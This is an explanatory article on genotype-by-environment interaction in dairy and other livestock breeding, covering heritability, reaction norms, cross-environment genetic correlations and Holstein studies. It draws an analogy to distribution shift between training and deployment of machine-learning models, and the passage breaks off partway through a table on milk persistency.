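# Genotype-by-environment interaction, cryptic genetic variation and distribution shift in AI

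## Basic terms from animal breeding and machine learning

A dairy bull gives no milk, so breeders rate him by his daughters' milk. Suppose those daughters are fed in barns, and another farmer buys the bull's semen to breed cows that will graze. That farmer has to rely on a rating obtained under different conditions from those the new cows will live in.

The barn in this case is the selection environment, meaning the conditions under which breeders raise, measure and choose their animals. The pasture is the target environment, where the offspring will actually live. *The ideal dairy cow for pasture-based systems* (Berry, 2026) describes what a cow has to do on pasture in Ireland. She walks almost 2 km a day between the field and the milking parlour, has to calve within a narrow window each year so that the herd's need for feed matches the growth of the grass, and has to get through spells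 when grass runs short. Genotype-by-environment interaction (G×E) occurs when the differences between genotypes change in size or order from one environment to another. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem, since they train and test a model on one body of data and people then use it on another.

### What an animal passes on

An animal's genotype is its genetic make-up, the particular versions of genes that it inherited from its two parents. Its phenotype is whatever one can observe or measure in it, such as its weight, its temperament or the kilograms of milk it gives after a calving. Tiezzi and Maltecca (2022), in *Genotype by Environment Interactions in Livestock Farming*, write the relation between the two as

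P = G + E + G×E

Here P is the measured phenotype, G the genetic contribution and E the contribution of the animal's surroundings. The last term accounts for how different genotypes may respond differently to the same surroundings. Livestock breeders have historically neglected it. Without it, they expect a bull's daughters to have the same advantage on every farm, say 3 kg of milk above their herd mates. Including the term allows that advantage to vary. In Tiezzi and Maltecca's hypothetical example, the daughters are 3 kg above their herd mates in one group and half a kilogram below them in another.

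Only part of G reaches the next generation in a predictable way. A parent passes on a random half of its genes, which breaks up combinations that worked well together in the parent. The breeding value is the part of an animal's genetic merit that it on average passes on. The Irish Cattle Breeding Federation (ICBF), in *Breeding Value* (2015), defines it as twice the expected performance of the offspring, because each offspring gets only half of its genes from the animal. (Tiezzi and Maltecca leave out the doubling, which changes the scale but not the ranking of the animals.) In a simulation study, *Influence of epistasis on response to genomic selection using complete sequence data*, genes interacted, so an animal's total genetic value no longer equalled its breeding value. The study therefore applied the definition literally, simulating 1,000 offspring of each animal by randomly chosen mates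 and working out its breeding value from them.

Dairy breeders call half of an animal's breeding value its predicted transmitting ability (PTA). The *Dairy Genetic Evaluation Glossary* of the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB) defines PTA as the difference an animal transmits to its offspring, compared with an average cow of the reference population. In ICBF's example, one bull has a PTA of 200 kg for milk and another has 150 kg. If their mates are of equal merit, the first bull's daughters should give 50 kg more per lactation on average. Individual daughters will differ widely from that average because no two get the same genes or the same surroundings.

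### Heritability

Breeding values differ from animal to animal, and the variance of those values (their average squared distance from the mean) is the additive genetic variance, V_A. It is what selection has to work with. In a herd where every cow had the same breeding value, choosing the best milkers as mothers would achieve nothing. Heritability compares this variance with the total variance in the phenotype, V_P. In the notation of Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*,

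h² = V_A / V_P

If milk yield in a population has a standard deviation of 1,000 kg, V_P is 1,000,000, and a V_A of 250,000 gives a heritability of 0.25. That is realistic for milk. In *Genotype x environment interaction for grazing versus confinement. I. Production traits*, Kearney and colleagues (2004) estimated heritabilities between 0.20 and 0.25 for the milk, fat and protein yields of US Holsteins. *Heritability Estimation Approaches Utilizing Genome‐Wide Data* distinguishes this narrow-sense heritability from broad-sense heritability, which counts all genetic variance, including the effects of gene combinations that parents cannot reliably pass on. Breeders mostly need the narrow-sense kind, and "heritability" below always means that.

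Hill remarks that many people misunderstand the term heritability. It describes differences between animals in one population under one range of conditions, and it changes when the population or the conditions change. A heritability of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of a cow's milk comes from her genes. If the cows in the example were spread over farms with more uneven feeding, so that V_P rose to 1,250,000, heritability would fall to 0.20 without any change in their genes.

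The additive variance can also change with the environment. Kearney and colleagues found only small differences in heritability between grazing and barn herds. *Do Genetics Determine the System, or Does the System Determine The Genetics?* gives their sample as 393 grazing herds and 432 others. In French dairy cattle, by contrast, *Modelling and estimation of genotype by environment interactions for production traits* reports that heritability mostly rose as farmers managed their herds more intensively for milk. Van Niekerk, Neser and colleagues (2026), in *Genotype by environment interaction under two production systems*, likewise found clear differences between South African herds on mixed rations and on pasture. A heritability estimate is therefore hard to use without knowing which population and environment it came from.

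### Estimating merit from offspring

One daughter's milk record is weak evidence about her father. Her yield also reflects her mother, the farm she lives on and the chance draw of genes she received. Breeders deal with the farm by comparing each daughter with herd mates in the same conditions, and they deal with much of the rest by averaging over many daughters. They then pull the average back towards zero, more strongly when there are few daughters. For a bull with n daughters by different, randomly chosen mothers, whose yields exceed those of their herd mates by D on average, the standard textbook estimate is

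estimated breeding value = D × 2n / (n + k), where k = (4 − h²) / h²

Suppose heritability is 0.25, so k is 15, and D is 300 kg. If the bull has 10 daughters, his estimated breeding value is 240 kg and his PTA is 120 kg. If he has 100 daughters with the same average, the figures rise to about 522 and 261 kg. As the number of daughters grows without limit, they approach 600 and 300 kg, so the PTA approaches D.

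Modern evaluations do the same on a larger scale with a method called best linear unbiased prediction, or BLUP. It estimates the effects of farms and years together with the breeding values of all the animals, using the records of every known relative. Hill points out that the data must include all the information used for selection, a condition breeders often cannot meet. More recently, breeders have added genomic selection, which rates an animal from markers across its DNA. According to CDCB's *Genetic Evaluations*, this lets them select an animal before it or its offspring have performance records. The link between markers and milk is still estimated from other animals' records, so the rating still depends on the conditions in which those animals lived.

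### The response to one generation of selection

Selection occurs when some animals leave more offspring than others because of their traits. A breeder may select deliberately, but selection can also happen without anyone intending it. Berry notes that farmers with seasonal pasture herds often cull heifers that fail to calve early, which selects for fertility whatever the breeding plan was. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the sharp distinction between artificial and natural selection a false dichotomy.

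How far the next generation moves depends on two quantities. The selection differential, S, is the difference between the mean of the chosen parents and the mean of the whole population. The expected response, R, is the difference between the mean of their offspring and that same population mean. The breeder's equation connects them:

R = h² × S

Suppose a population averages 9,000 kg of milk and a breeder picks mothers that average 10,000 kg, along with fathers of equivalent merit. The selection differential, S, is 1,000 kg. With a heritability of 0.25, the offspring should average 9,250 kg, a gain of 250 kg. The other 750 kg do not carry over because the chosen cows owed much of their lead to good feed, good health and other advantages that their calves will not inherit. If the breeder selects only the mothers and uses average fathers, S drops to 500 kg and the gain to 125 kg.

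Strictly, the equation covers only one generation, because selection changes how common each gene version is and therefore how much variance is left for the next. Geneticists usually deal with this by assuming infinitely many genes, each with an infinitesimal effect, so that selection hardly alters how common any one version is. Hill calls this assumption biologically unrealistic but defends it on its results. He charts the milk yields of US Holsteins from 1957, when the average cow gave 5,859 kg, and finds the genetic gain since then both spectacular and in line with the theory. This is good evidence that the method works, but it is field data from an industry, and Hill knew of no experiment that had formally tested the whole process of estimation and prediction in live animals. He also cites an analysis that found wide gaps between predicted and actual responses to selection, but says it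 took too little account of sampling error.

The equation uses h² and S measured in the selection environment and predicts the response in that environment. To predict how much selection in barns will improve performance on pasture, a breeder also needs the genetic correlation between performance in the two places.

### Training, fine-tuning and testing a model

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls these strengths weights and describes training as the process of adjusting them. The training procedure runs the model on an example, measures the error, changes the weights slightly to reduce it,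 and repeats this a vast number of times.

Developers train language models, which produce text, in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights through further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data. A developer may fine-tune a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do one job well, such as answering a shop's customers. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) includes a trade-off in its definition of specialisation: the model becomes more reliable within its task but may perform less well on inputs far outside it.

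A model can score well on its training examples just by memorising them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them only to score the finished model, which is called held-out testing. If the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, the test is in-distribution, and a good score is a fair guide to how well the model will do on further cases from that source. A test on cases from a different range is out-of-distribution.

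Chance also affects training. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called the random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that in fine-tuning, the seed affects the order of the training data and the initial values of the parameters. A developer who changes only the seed gets a somewhat different model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a small Meta model five times on the same harmless data with the same settings. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

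Some of that spread may have come from the partly random way a model ordinarily picks its words. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) removed this randomness by having the model always pick the most likely word. Scores still varied between seeds, by roughly twice the 3.4 percentage points of sampling error expected from a test of 1,000 questions. If a developer trains only one model with each of two methods, a small difference in their scores is therefore poor evidence that one method is better than the other.

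### Deployment and distribution shift

Deployment is the release of a model into actual use, where users' requests may differ from its training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as the condition p_train ≠ p_test, where p_train and p_test describe how likely different cases are in training and afterwards. Distribution shift can affect the shop's model in several ways. New customers may write in a style that is rare in the training data, although the right answer to each question stays the same (covariate shift). A postal strike may raise late parcels from a tenth of all complaints to half, while each kind of complaint is worded as before (label shift). Or the shop may shorten its returns period, making a previously correct answer wrong (concept shift).

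Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied the first form with real requests. They took English-language prompts from a collection of a million that people had sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024, and sorted them by date, type of user and place. They fine-tuned a model on one slice, such as early requests or requests from Tokyo, and tested it on another. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second model on data from the slice under test, excluding the test questions. A third model judged which of the two answered better.

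Over 192 such pairings, the model from the wrong slice lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% where the slices were different groups of users. Two equally good models would each lose less than half the time, because some comparisons are ties, so these figures don't mean that quality fell by 73% or 88%. Delay alone could have a smaller effect. In one case, a model with data from the first months lost 53% of its comparisons in month seven and tied another 15%. The models were small by current standards, and the study doesn't show how far the largest ones share the weakness.

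### The question the two fields share

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The grazier with a barn-tested bull has the same worry about the bull's daughters. Breeders and developers choose among candidates in conditions they can arrange and measure, then use the chosen animals and models in different conditions. They need to know what good performance under selection implies about behaviour elsewhere, in particular whether the best candidates will still be the best and whether the new conditions will bring out anything that did not show in the old ones.

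## How rankings reverse between environments

One bull's daughters may outperform another's both in the barn and on pasture, but by a different margin. Breeders call this a scale effect, and it changes how much a farmer gains by choosing the better bull. If the first bull's daughters do better in the barn but worse on pasture, breeders call it rank reversal, or reranking, and which bull is better depends on where the cows are kept.

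### Lines that spread and lines that cross

Tiezzi and Maltecca illustrate a scale effect with an invented trial of two pig breeds on three diets. On corn, breed B grows faster than breed A. On vegetable oil, which holds more energy, both breeds grow faster and B's lead increases. On distillers' grains, which hold less, both grow more slowly and the lead shrinks. Plotting growth against the energy in the diet gives each breed a line, called its reaction norm, which shows what one genotype produces across a range of environments. Here the two lines move further apart as energy increases. A farmer who wants fast growth would choose breed B whichever of the three diets they used.

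Rankings reverse where reaction norms cross. Breeders may then lose some of the response to selection because they select the wrong animals (Mulder 2017, *Unravelling genotype-by-environment interactions*). Any two linear reaction norms with different slopes cross somewhere, but the crossing matters only if it falls within the range of conditions that farmers use.

Falconer (1990), in *Selection in different environments*, plotted the heights of ten inbred lines of a tobacco species, *Nicotiana rustica*, that other researchers had grown under eight combinations of sowing date and planting density. Of the 45 possible pairs of lines, seven crossed between the environment with the shortest plants and the one with the tallest, so the taller line in one of these environments was the shorter line in the other. Another 37 pairs crossed only outside that range, and one pair ran parallel.

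The cross-environment genetic correlation, r_g, summarizes all these crossings as the correlation between breeding values for the same trait in two environments. It equals 1 if the lines are parallel, and also if they fan out from a single point outside the range, so a pure scale effect leaves it at 1. Crossings inside the range lower it. For the tobacco lines it was 0.93. If breeding values follow a bell curve, the share of pairs that change order is arccos(r_g)/π, with the angle in radians. That gives 12% for a correlation of 0.93, not far from the 16% that Falconer counted. The share is 20% at a correlation of 0.8, 30% at 0.6, and 50% at zero, the same as if the ranking in the second environment were random.

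### One trait treated as two

D. S. Falconer, a geneticist at Edinburgh, had proposed this use of the correlation decades earlier. In *The Problem of Environment and Selection* (1952), he treated performance in two environments as two genetically correlated traits. Milk yield in the barn and milk yield on pasture are then related like height and weight, with some genes affecting both and others mainly affecting one. Geneticists already knew how to predict the change in one trait when a breeder selects on another, so Falconer could apply that theory to performance in different environments.

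A cow usually spends her life in one system, so breeders can't measure both of her "traits" and instead estimate the correlation between them from relatives. *Evolution of genetic variability in a spatially heterogeneous environment* describes the standard design, in which researchers breed families of half-siblings and raise some members of every family in each environment. The correlation is high if the families that do best in one environment also do best in the other. Dairy farmers run an unplanned version of this experiment whenever they use the same bull's semen on different kinds of farm.

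The formula for the gain follows from the breeder's equation, R = h² × S. The selection differential S can be written as i × σ_P, where σ_P is the standard deviation of the phenotype and i, the selection intensity, is the number of such standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average. Since h is the ratio of the genetic standard deviation σ_A to σ_P, the response to selecting directly in environment 2 is

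R₂ = i × h₂ × σ_A2

If the breeder selects in environment 1 and the offspring live in environment 2, the response there is

CR₂ = i × h₁ × r_g × σ_A2

The CR stands for correlated response. The factor h₁ measures how closely an animal's own performance in environment 1 tracks its breeding value there, and r_g how closely that breeding value tracks the one in environment 2. Multiplying by σ_A2 turns the result into kilograms of milk in environment 2. With the same intensity in both places, the ratio of indirect to direct gain is

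CR₂ / R₂ = r_g × h₁ / h₂

Suppose that heritability is 0.25 and the genetic standard deviation is 500 kg both in barns and on pasture, and that the selection intensity i is 1. Direct selection on pasture then gains 250 kg per generation. If the genetic correlation r_g between the two environments is 0.8, selection in barns gains 200 kg on pasture. If the genetic standard deviation on pasture is instead 400 kg, with the same heritability, direct selection gains 200 kg and indirect selection gains 160 kg. The smaller standard deviation reduces both gains by a fifth, so selection in barns still achieves 80% of the gain from direct selection on pasture.

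Indirect selection can outperform direct selection if heritability is much higher in the selection environment. If heritability on pasture is 0.20, heritability in barns would have to exceed 0.31 when r_g is 0.8, and 0.56 when r_g is 0.6. Falconer thought in 1952 that this would seldom happen, and that only the prospect of a great increase in heritability could justify selecting outside the environment where the improved breed has to live. He was disagreeing with J. Hammond, who in 1947 had advised breeders to select for a trait in the conditions that let it develop most fully.

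Experiments have mostly supported Falconer. In his 1990 review, direct responses nearly always exceeded correlated ones. In one experiment he describes, Nielsen and Andersen selected mice for growth over five generations, some on a normal diet and some on a diet with less protein. The low-protein diet reduced growth by only 16%, yet the genetic correlation estimated from the responses was 0.25 for upward selection and 0.29 for downward selection. Falconer also lists three experiments on mice and rats, including one with a diet heavily diluted with cellulose, that found no detectable difference between direct and correlated responses, which gave a correlation of 1. A breeder therefore can't judge the correlation by how drastic a change in conditions looks.

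### What happens with distance

Barn and pasture make two environments, but farms also differ by degrees, in their feed, heat or management. Kolmodin and Bijma (2004), in *Response to mass selection when the genotype by environment interaction is modelled*, describe each animal's breeding value with a straight line:

g(x) = a + bx

x is the quality of the environment, measured in standard deviations from the average farm. The intercept a is the animal's breeding value on an average farm, and the slope b is its environmental sensitivity. Kolmodin and Bijma measure both as deviations from the population's average line, so the daughters of a bull with b = 0 respond to better conditions just as the average cow does.

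Suppose one bull has a = 0.6 and b = 0.6, and a second has a = 1.0 and b = −0.2. On a good farm (x = +1) their breeding values are 1.2 and 0.8, so the first bull is better. On a poor farm (x = −1) they are 0 and 1.2, so the second is better. The lines cross at x = 0.5. A breeder who tests only on good farms would choose the first bull, although the second is also better on the average farm (x = 0).

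For a whole population one needs the variance of the intercepts, V_a, the variance of the slopes, V_b, and the covariance between intercept and slope, C. The genetic covariance between environments x₁ and x₂ is then

V_a + C(x₁ + x₂) + V_b x₁x₂

Setting x₁ and x₂ to the same value gives the genetic variance in that environment. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

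Suppose V_a = 1, V_b = 0.25 and C = 0. At x = −1 and x = +1, the variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the covariance between the two environments is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the correlation is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. For the same animals at x = −2 and x = +2, the variance rises to 2 and the covariance falls to 1 − 1 = 0. The correlation is then zero, so breeding values on very good farms do not predict those on very poor ones.

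If a breeder selects at x = +1, the response at any other x is proportional to the covariance between the two environments, which here is 1 + 0.25x.

| Environment where the offspring live (x) | Genetic correlation with x = +1 | Gain, as a share of the gain at x = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.95 | 120% |
| +1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 80% |
| −1 | 0.60 | 60% |
| −2 | 0.32 | 40% |
| −4 | 0.00 | 0% |
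| −6 | −0.14 | −40% |

The gain is larger at x = +2 than where the breeder selected, because genetic differences are larger there. It shrinks steadily in the other direction, reaching zero at x = −4. Beyond that point, selection makes the offspring worse than if the breeder had picked parents at random. If farms follow a bell curve, only about one in 30,000 lies that far below the average, so a breeder supplying ordinary farms in one country has little reason to fear a negative response. The risk is greater for animals sent outside the original range of farms. Kolmodin and Bijma consider straight lines reasonable for the conditions that livestock normally meet, but the model is less reliable further out, where it predicts the worst results.

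The point of zero gain also depends on where the breeder selects. With no covariance between intercept and slope, it lies at −V_a/(V_b × x_s), where x_s is the selection environment. Selecting at x = +2 instead of +1 moves it from −4 to −2, and about one farm in 44 falls below −2. Testing animals in exceptionally good conditions therefore brings the region of zero or negative response closer to typical farms. An average correlation can hide how far correlations fall between distant environments. In *Genotype-by-environment interactions for feed efficiency traits in Nellore cattle* (2023), the correlations averaged just over 0.8 but fell to between 0.22 and 0.26 for the most extreme pair of environments.

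Kolmodin and Bijma also used the model to find the best environment for testing animals that breeders select on their own performance. If heritability is the same everywhere, the best environment is the target environment. If heritability is highest on average farms, the best environment is somewhat closer to the average. With no covariances, its position is x_target multiplied by the heritability of the slope and divided by the heritability of the intercept. If the slope's heritability is 0.4, the intercept's is 0.5 and the target is x = +1, the best position is x = +0.8. Hammond's advice therefore has some merit, but the correction it calls for is small unless heritability changes a great deal. Bulls judged by their daughters have more accurate breeding values to begin with, and for them Kolmodin and Bijma recommend records from conditions close to the future target.

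### Why selection in good conditions raises sensitivity

Half of the first bull's breeding value on the good farm came from his steep slope, which lowered it on the poor farm. Breeders who select the best performers in good conditions tend to choose animals like him, and so unintentionally raise the population's environmental sensitivity. In the linear model, the change in average slope is proportional to C + V_b × x_s. With the numbers above, the change is positive for selection at x = +1 and equally large but negative for selection at x = −1.

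J. L. Jinks and V. Connolly reported this pattern in 1973 from experiments on a fungus, *Schizophyllum commune*. Connolly and Simchen (1973), in *Two-environment selection with inbreeding in Schizophyllum commune*, point out that the species is convenient because researchers can clone it and so measure the same individual in several environments. Jinks and Connolly (1975), in *Determination of the environmental sensitivity of selection lines by the selection environment*, grew the parents of ten lines that they had selected for fast or slow growth over eight generations. They used five temperatures between 15 and 35 °C and measured sensitivity as the slope of growth on temperature. Lines selected for fast growth in a good environment had become more sensitive than lines selected for fast growth in a poor one. Among lines selected for slow growth, those selected in the poor environment were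 the more sensitive.

Jinks and Pooni (1982), in *Determination of the environmental sensitivity of selection lines of Nicotiana rustica*, repeated the test on 81 inbred tobacco lines in 15 environments. The tall lines they chose in the best environment were more sensitive to the environment than those chosen in the poorest, and lines chosen in the average environment fell in between.

Falconer then tested what he named the Jinks-Connolly rule more broadly in a 1990 review. He called selection antagonistic if it pushes a trait in the opposite direction to the environment, as when a breeder selects for fast growth on poor feed, and synergistic if both push the same way. The rule says that antagonistic selection lowers sensitivity and synergistic selection raises it. It held in 30 of the 42 selected lines from seven published experiments on the fungus, mice, pigs and flour beetles. In pigs,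 selection for weight gain raised sensitivity by about 30% on full feed, as expected, but also raised it by about 10% on restricted feed, where the rule predicts a decrease.

Some of these exceptions may be measurement errors. Falconer calculated sensitivity by dividing a line's difference between two environments by the same difference in unselected animals. When the unselected difference is small, a minor error in it changes the result greatly. For beetles laying eggs under heat stress and cold stress, the unselected difference was 1.9 eggs, and the calculated sensitivities of the two selected lines were −2.0 and 15.7.

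Other exceptions may be real, because the rule doesn't follow from theory in every case. Selecting upwards in a poor environment lowers sensitivity only if performance improves more there than in the good one. By the formulas above, this happens only if r_g is less than the genetic standard deviation in the poor environment divided by that in the good one. If the genetic standard deviation is one and a half times as large in the good environment, the limit is 0.67. With a correlation of 0.8, selection on poor farms would still raise sensitivity, because performance would improve more on good farms. A strong scale effect can therefore break the rule even when few animals change rank.

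The linear model gives the same result through the covariance C. If intercept and slope have a correlation of 0.4, C is 0.2 in the example, and the average slope stays constant only if the breeder selects at x = −0.8, well below the average farm. Selecting at x = −0.5 would still raise the average slope.

Falconer's 21 comparisons all fit a weaker rule, that lines are less sensitive after antagonistic selection than after synergistic selection in the same direction. This support is less independent than it seems because, as Falconer notes, the rule restates the principle that direct responses generally exceed correlated ones. A breeder can use the rule to predict which of two testing environments will produce the more sensitive animals, but it doesn't guarantee that testing in the poorer one will make animals less sensitive than they were before.

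Animals can become more sensitive to their environment and still improve in poor conditions. For lines selected upwards in good environments, Falconer split the gain there into a change in mean performance over both environments and a change in sensitivity. The change in the mean accounted for between 49% and 99% of the gain. A share of exactly half would mean that performance in the poor environment stayed the same. In ten of the eleven results he lists, the share was above half, so those lines also improved in poor environments, though by less than in good ones.

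Falconer withdrew his 1989 textbook suggestion, generalised from mice, that breeders who want the best average over both environments could do better by selecting in the poor one. He did so because the expected change in the mean is the same size for upward and downward selection in a given environment. If selecting in the poor environment is the better way to raise the mean, it must also be the better way to lower it. Lowering a trait in a poor environment is synergistic selection, so antagonistic selection cannot be better in both directions. Yet in his review, antagonistic selection changed the mean more in 14 comparisons and synergistic selection in 5. He tentatively suggested that animals may respond unequally to upward and downward selection, and left open whether the advantage of antagonistic selection was real.

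Livestock breeders usually select under conditions that, by the rule, raise sensitivity. Pig breeders test their animals under standardised conditions to compare them fairly, according to *Genotype x environment interactions in pig breeding programmes*, but conditions may differ on the commercial farms that fatten the pigs. Jinks and Connolly thought that high-performing lines were probably as sensitive as possible because of the quality of the environments in which people usually select. Improvements in feeding and management add to the effect. Kolmodin and Bijma cite earlier work in which selection for high performance in a steadily improving environment made a population more sensitive.

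Selection can also favor sensitivity to the environment within a single barn. High-yielding cows owe part of their lead to small accidents of environment, and the more sensitive cows benefit most when those accidents are favorable. Falconer therefore expected ordinary selection for high performance to increase the variation that such accidents cause. He saw evidence for this in the many selection experiments where heritability fell while total variance stayed the same or grew.

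Selection can also reduce sensitivity sharply. In a 1988 experiment that Falconer describes, Thompson and Rook raised fruit flies with an eye mutation at two temperatures. These flies develop more eye facets in the cooler environment, so the researchers selected for fewer facets there and for more in the warmer one. They then bred the chosen flies from both groups together. After 14 generations, the difference in facet number between the two temperatures was 24% of its original size in males and 30% in females. (Breeding livestock for lower sensitivity is harder, and a later section covers it.) Lower sensitivity isn't always an improvement, though. Mice build larger nests in the cold, and a line that had lost this response would be worse off.

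### The correlations at which breeders act

Breeders commonly take G×E seriously when the genetic correlation between environments falls below about 0.8, a threshold they trace to a 1959 paper by the geneticist Alan Robertson. *The superiority of multi-trait models with genotype-by-environment interactions* cites him for 0.80 as the threshold of biological importance, and *Breeding for robustness*, a study of farmed tilapia, cites him for the value below which breeding programmes should take reranking into account. With equal heritabilities, a breeder who selects in the wrong environment at a correlation of 0.8 loses a fifth of the possible gain. The loss is almost the same just above and just below 0.8, so the exact cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and *Definition of Environmental Variables and Critical Periods to Evaluate Heat Tolerance* lists both 0.70 and 0.80 as common choices.

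A correlation below 0.8 doesn't by itself justify a separate breeding programme for each environment, because two programmes each have fewer animals to choose from, which also reduces genetic gain. In *Optimization of dairy cattle breeding programs for different environment*, Mulder, Veerkamp and colleagues (2006) predicted the average genetic gain over two equally important environments under various breeding strategies. Above a correlation of 0.61, the best strategy was a single programme that tested every bull through daughters in both environments. Below 0.61, two programmes that each tested bulls only in their own environment did better. *Genomic selection improves the possibility of applying multiple breeding programs* (2019) calls this value the break-even correlation.

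The 0.61 figure is a model's prediction for dairy cattle and depends on the model's assumptions. Heritability and the number of daughters per bull made little difference to it, but the intensity of selection mattered a lot. When breeders selected more intensely, separate programmes were best up to correlations of 0.70 to 0.80. They were less suitable if one environment accounted for less than 10 to 20% of the breeding goal. The strategies differed by only 2 to 12% in average gain for correlations between 0.50 and 1, so choosing the wrong one would lose little. Mulder and Bijma found in *Benefits of cooperation between breeding programs* that separate programmes could still gain in the first generations by selecting sires and dams from each other, at correlations as low as 0.40 to 0.60.

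Breeders often can't tell which side of a threshold a correlation falls on. For the age at which Yorkshire pigs reach 100 kg, *The superiority of multi-trait models* reports a correlation of 0.618 between populations in Beijing and Fujian, with a standard error of 0.145. The range within two standard errors is about 0.33 to 0.91. A breeder should probably run two programmes if the true value is near 0.33, but could reasonably ignore the interaction if it is near 0.91.

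## Cattle bred for barns and feedlots, kept on pasture and in the tropics

Holstein dairy cattle are an unusually good test of these predictions because farmers use semen from the same bulls in barns, on pasture and in hot countries. In most countries, breeders choose which bulls will sire the next generation using records that come mainly from cows that eat stored feed.

### American bulls in barns and on grass

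Kearney and colleagues, in *Genotype x environment interaction for grazing versus confinement. I. Production traits*, compared Holsteins in US herds that grazed for at least six months of the year with Holsteins in confinement herds of similar size. SARE, a sustainable-farming programme of the US Department of Agriculture, funded the project. The project's final report, *Optimum Genetic Selection of Cattle for Pasture-Based Dairies*, lists 34,566 grazing cows and 60,667 confined ones.

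The researchers first checked how well the bulls' official ratings predicted their daughters' milk. For every 100 kg difference the ratings predicted between two bulls' daughters, the actual difference was 99 kg in confinement herds and 78 kg in grazing herds. The smaller difference in grazing herds is mostly a scale effect. The genetic correlations between the two systems were 0.89 for milk, 0.88 for fat and 0.91 for protein, so true breeding values for yield changed order only a little.

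Kearney and colleagues then rated each bull twice, once from his grazing daughters and once from his confined daughters. These ratings agreed much less well, with rank correlations of 0.59 for milk, 0.63 for fat and 0.66 for protein. The top 100 bulls moved 27 places on average. For milk, 16 of them moved more than 50 places, according to SARE.

Much of the gap between 0.59 and 0.89 probably comes from chance, because each bull's two ratings rested on separate, limited sets of daughters. With a heritability of 0.25 and 35 daughters in each system, the two ratings would correlate at only 0.70 even if the bulls' true order were the same in both. With a true correlation of 0.89, they would correlate at 0.62, which is what the researchers found for milk before converting the ratings to ranks. Chance may not explain the whole gap, because the rank correlation was still only 0.62 among bulls with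 at least 25 daughters in each system. But heavily used bulls also tend to be similar in merit, which lowers the correlation too.

Kearney and colleagues concluded that the differences did not justify a separate evaluation for each system. The main reason is that breeders who test bulls in barns choose from far more candidates, which outweighs the slight mismatch with grazing conditions. SARE cites an earlier estimate that, at a correlation of 0.9, graziers would have to test 500 to 700 young bulls of their own each year to match the progress they already get from barn-tested bulls. It also estimates that a heifer sired by an artificial-insemination bull is worth at least $210 more over her life than one sired by a bull from another grazing herd.

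The conclusion is less secure for the lowest-yielding farms. The genetic correlation between the highest- and lowest-yielding quarters of the grazing herds was 0.82 for milk and 0.85 for protein, compared with 1 between the same quarters of the confinement herds. Of the 99 grazing herds in the lowest quarter, 86 were in Louisiana, where hot summers probably cause shortages of grass. SARE warns that in such herds the differences between the daughters of different bulls may be only half as large as the official ratings predict.

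The grazing herds are also on pasture for six months, so the two kinds of herd may feed their cows in much the same way for the other half of the year. A parallel Canadian comparison in the SARE project found correlations of about 0.90 for yield, and the researchers suggest that the long winter indoors is one reason. Farms that graze all year could show more reranking.

### South African herds

South African dairy farms differ more sharply in how they feed their cows. Most cows with milk records there eat a total mixed ration, a complete feed of forage and concentrates brought to them, and the rest live mainly on pasture. Neser, van Wyk and Ducrocq (2014) compared 100,975 first-lactation cows on mixed rations with 22,083 on pasture in *A preliminary investigation into genotype x environment interaction in South African Holstein*.

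The pasture cows averaged 6,366 kg of milk, 23% less than the 8,221 kg from cows fed mixed rations. But the genetic correlation between milk yields in the two systems was 0.90, with a standard error of 0.027. A farmer who moves from mixed rations to pasture should therefore expect much less milk but can keep buying semen from nearly the same bulls. Even a large fall in average yield is not evidence that bulls rank differently on pasture, because it can affect every bull's daughters alike.

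For age at first calving, the correlation between the two systems was only 0.28 (standard error 0.12). At that value, 41% of pairs of bulls change order between the systems, compared with 14% at 0.90, so a bull's rating in one system predicts little about his daughters in the other. Heifers on pasture first calved 37.5 days later on average. Selection for this trait would be slow in either system because its heritability was about 0.06 in both.

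Neser and colleagues estimated the heritability of milk production at 0.23 on mixed rations and 0.32 on pasture. By the formula for indirect selection, even for milk, choosing cows on their own records in mixed-ration herds would then achieve only 76% of the gain on pasture that direct selection would. Selecting on pasture would improve milk on mixed rations 6% faster than direct selection there, if breeders could select equally intensely. Falconer expected such cases to be rare. This asymmetry depends on the difference in heritability, which the US herds hardly showed, and it mostly disappears for bulls with hundreds of daughters.

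Ducrocq, Cadet and colleagues (2022), in *Two approaches to account for genotype-by-environment interactions for production traits and age*, divided 257,836 South African cows by region instead of by feeding system. The correlations for milk between three of the four regions were 0.75, 0.83 and 0.87. (The published milk figures for the fourth region repeat those for age at first calving, apparently by mistake.) Dividing the herds by long-term rainfall described the milk data better than dividing them by region. Among herds whose feeding was known, about 80% relied on pasture in the wettest group (more than 755 mm of rain a year), compared with about 2% in the driest (less than 547 mm). The correlation for milk between these two groups was 0.83.

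Rainfall worked well here because it largely determines how farmers feed their cows, but summer humidity and summer heat fitted the data better for age at first calving. The same move from one farm to another can therefore be a small change for one trait and a large one for another.

### How fast the milk dries up

A cow's total yield for a lactation doesn't show how her yield changed over the months. Daily yield peaks some weeks after calving and then declines, and breeders call a cow persistent if the decline is slow. To separate the amount of milk from persistency, Van Niekerk and colleagues fitted a level and a slope to each cow's monthly milk records from day 6 to day 300 of lactation, in 74 mixed-ration herds and 22 pasture herds.

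| Lactation | Genetic correlation for level of milk yield | Genetic correlation for persistency |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.93 | 0.55 |
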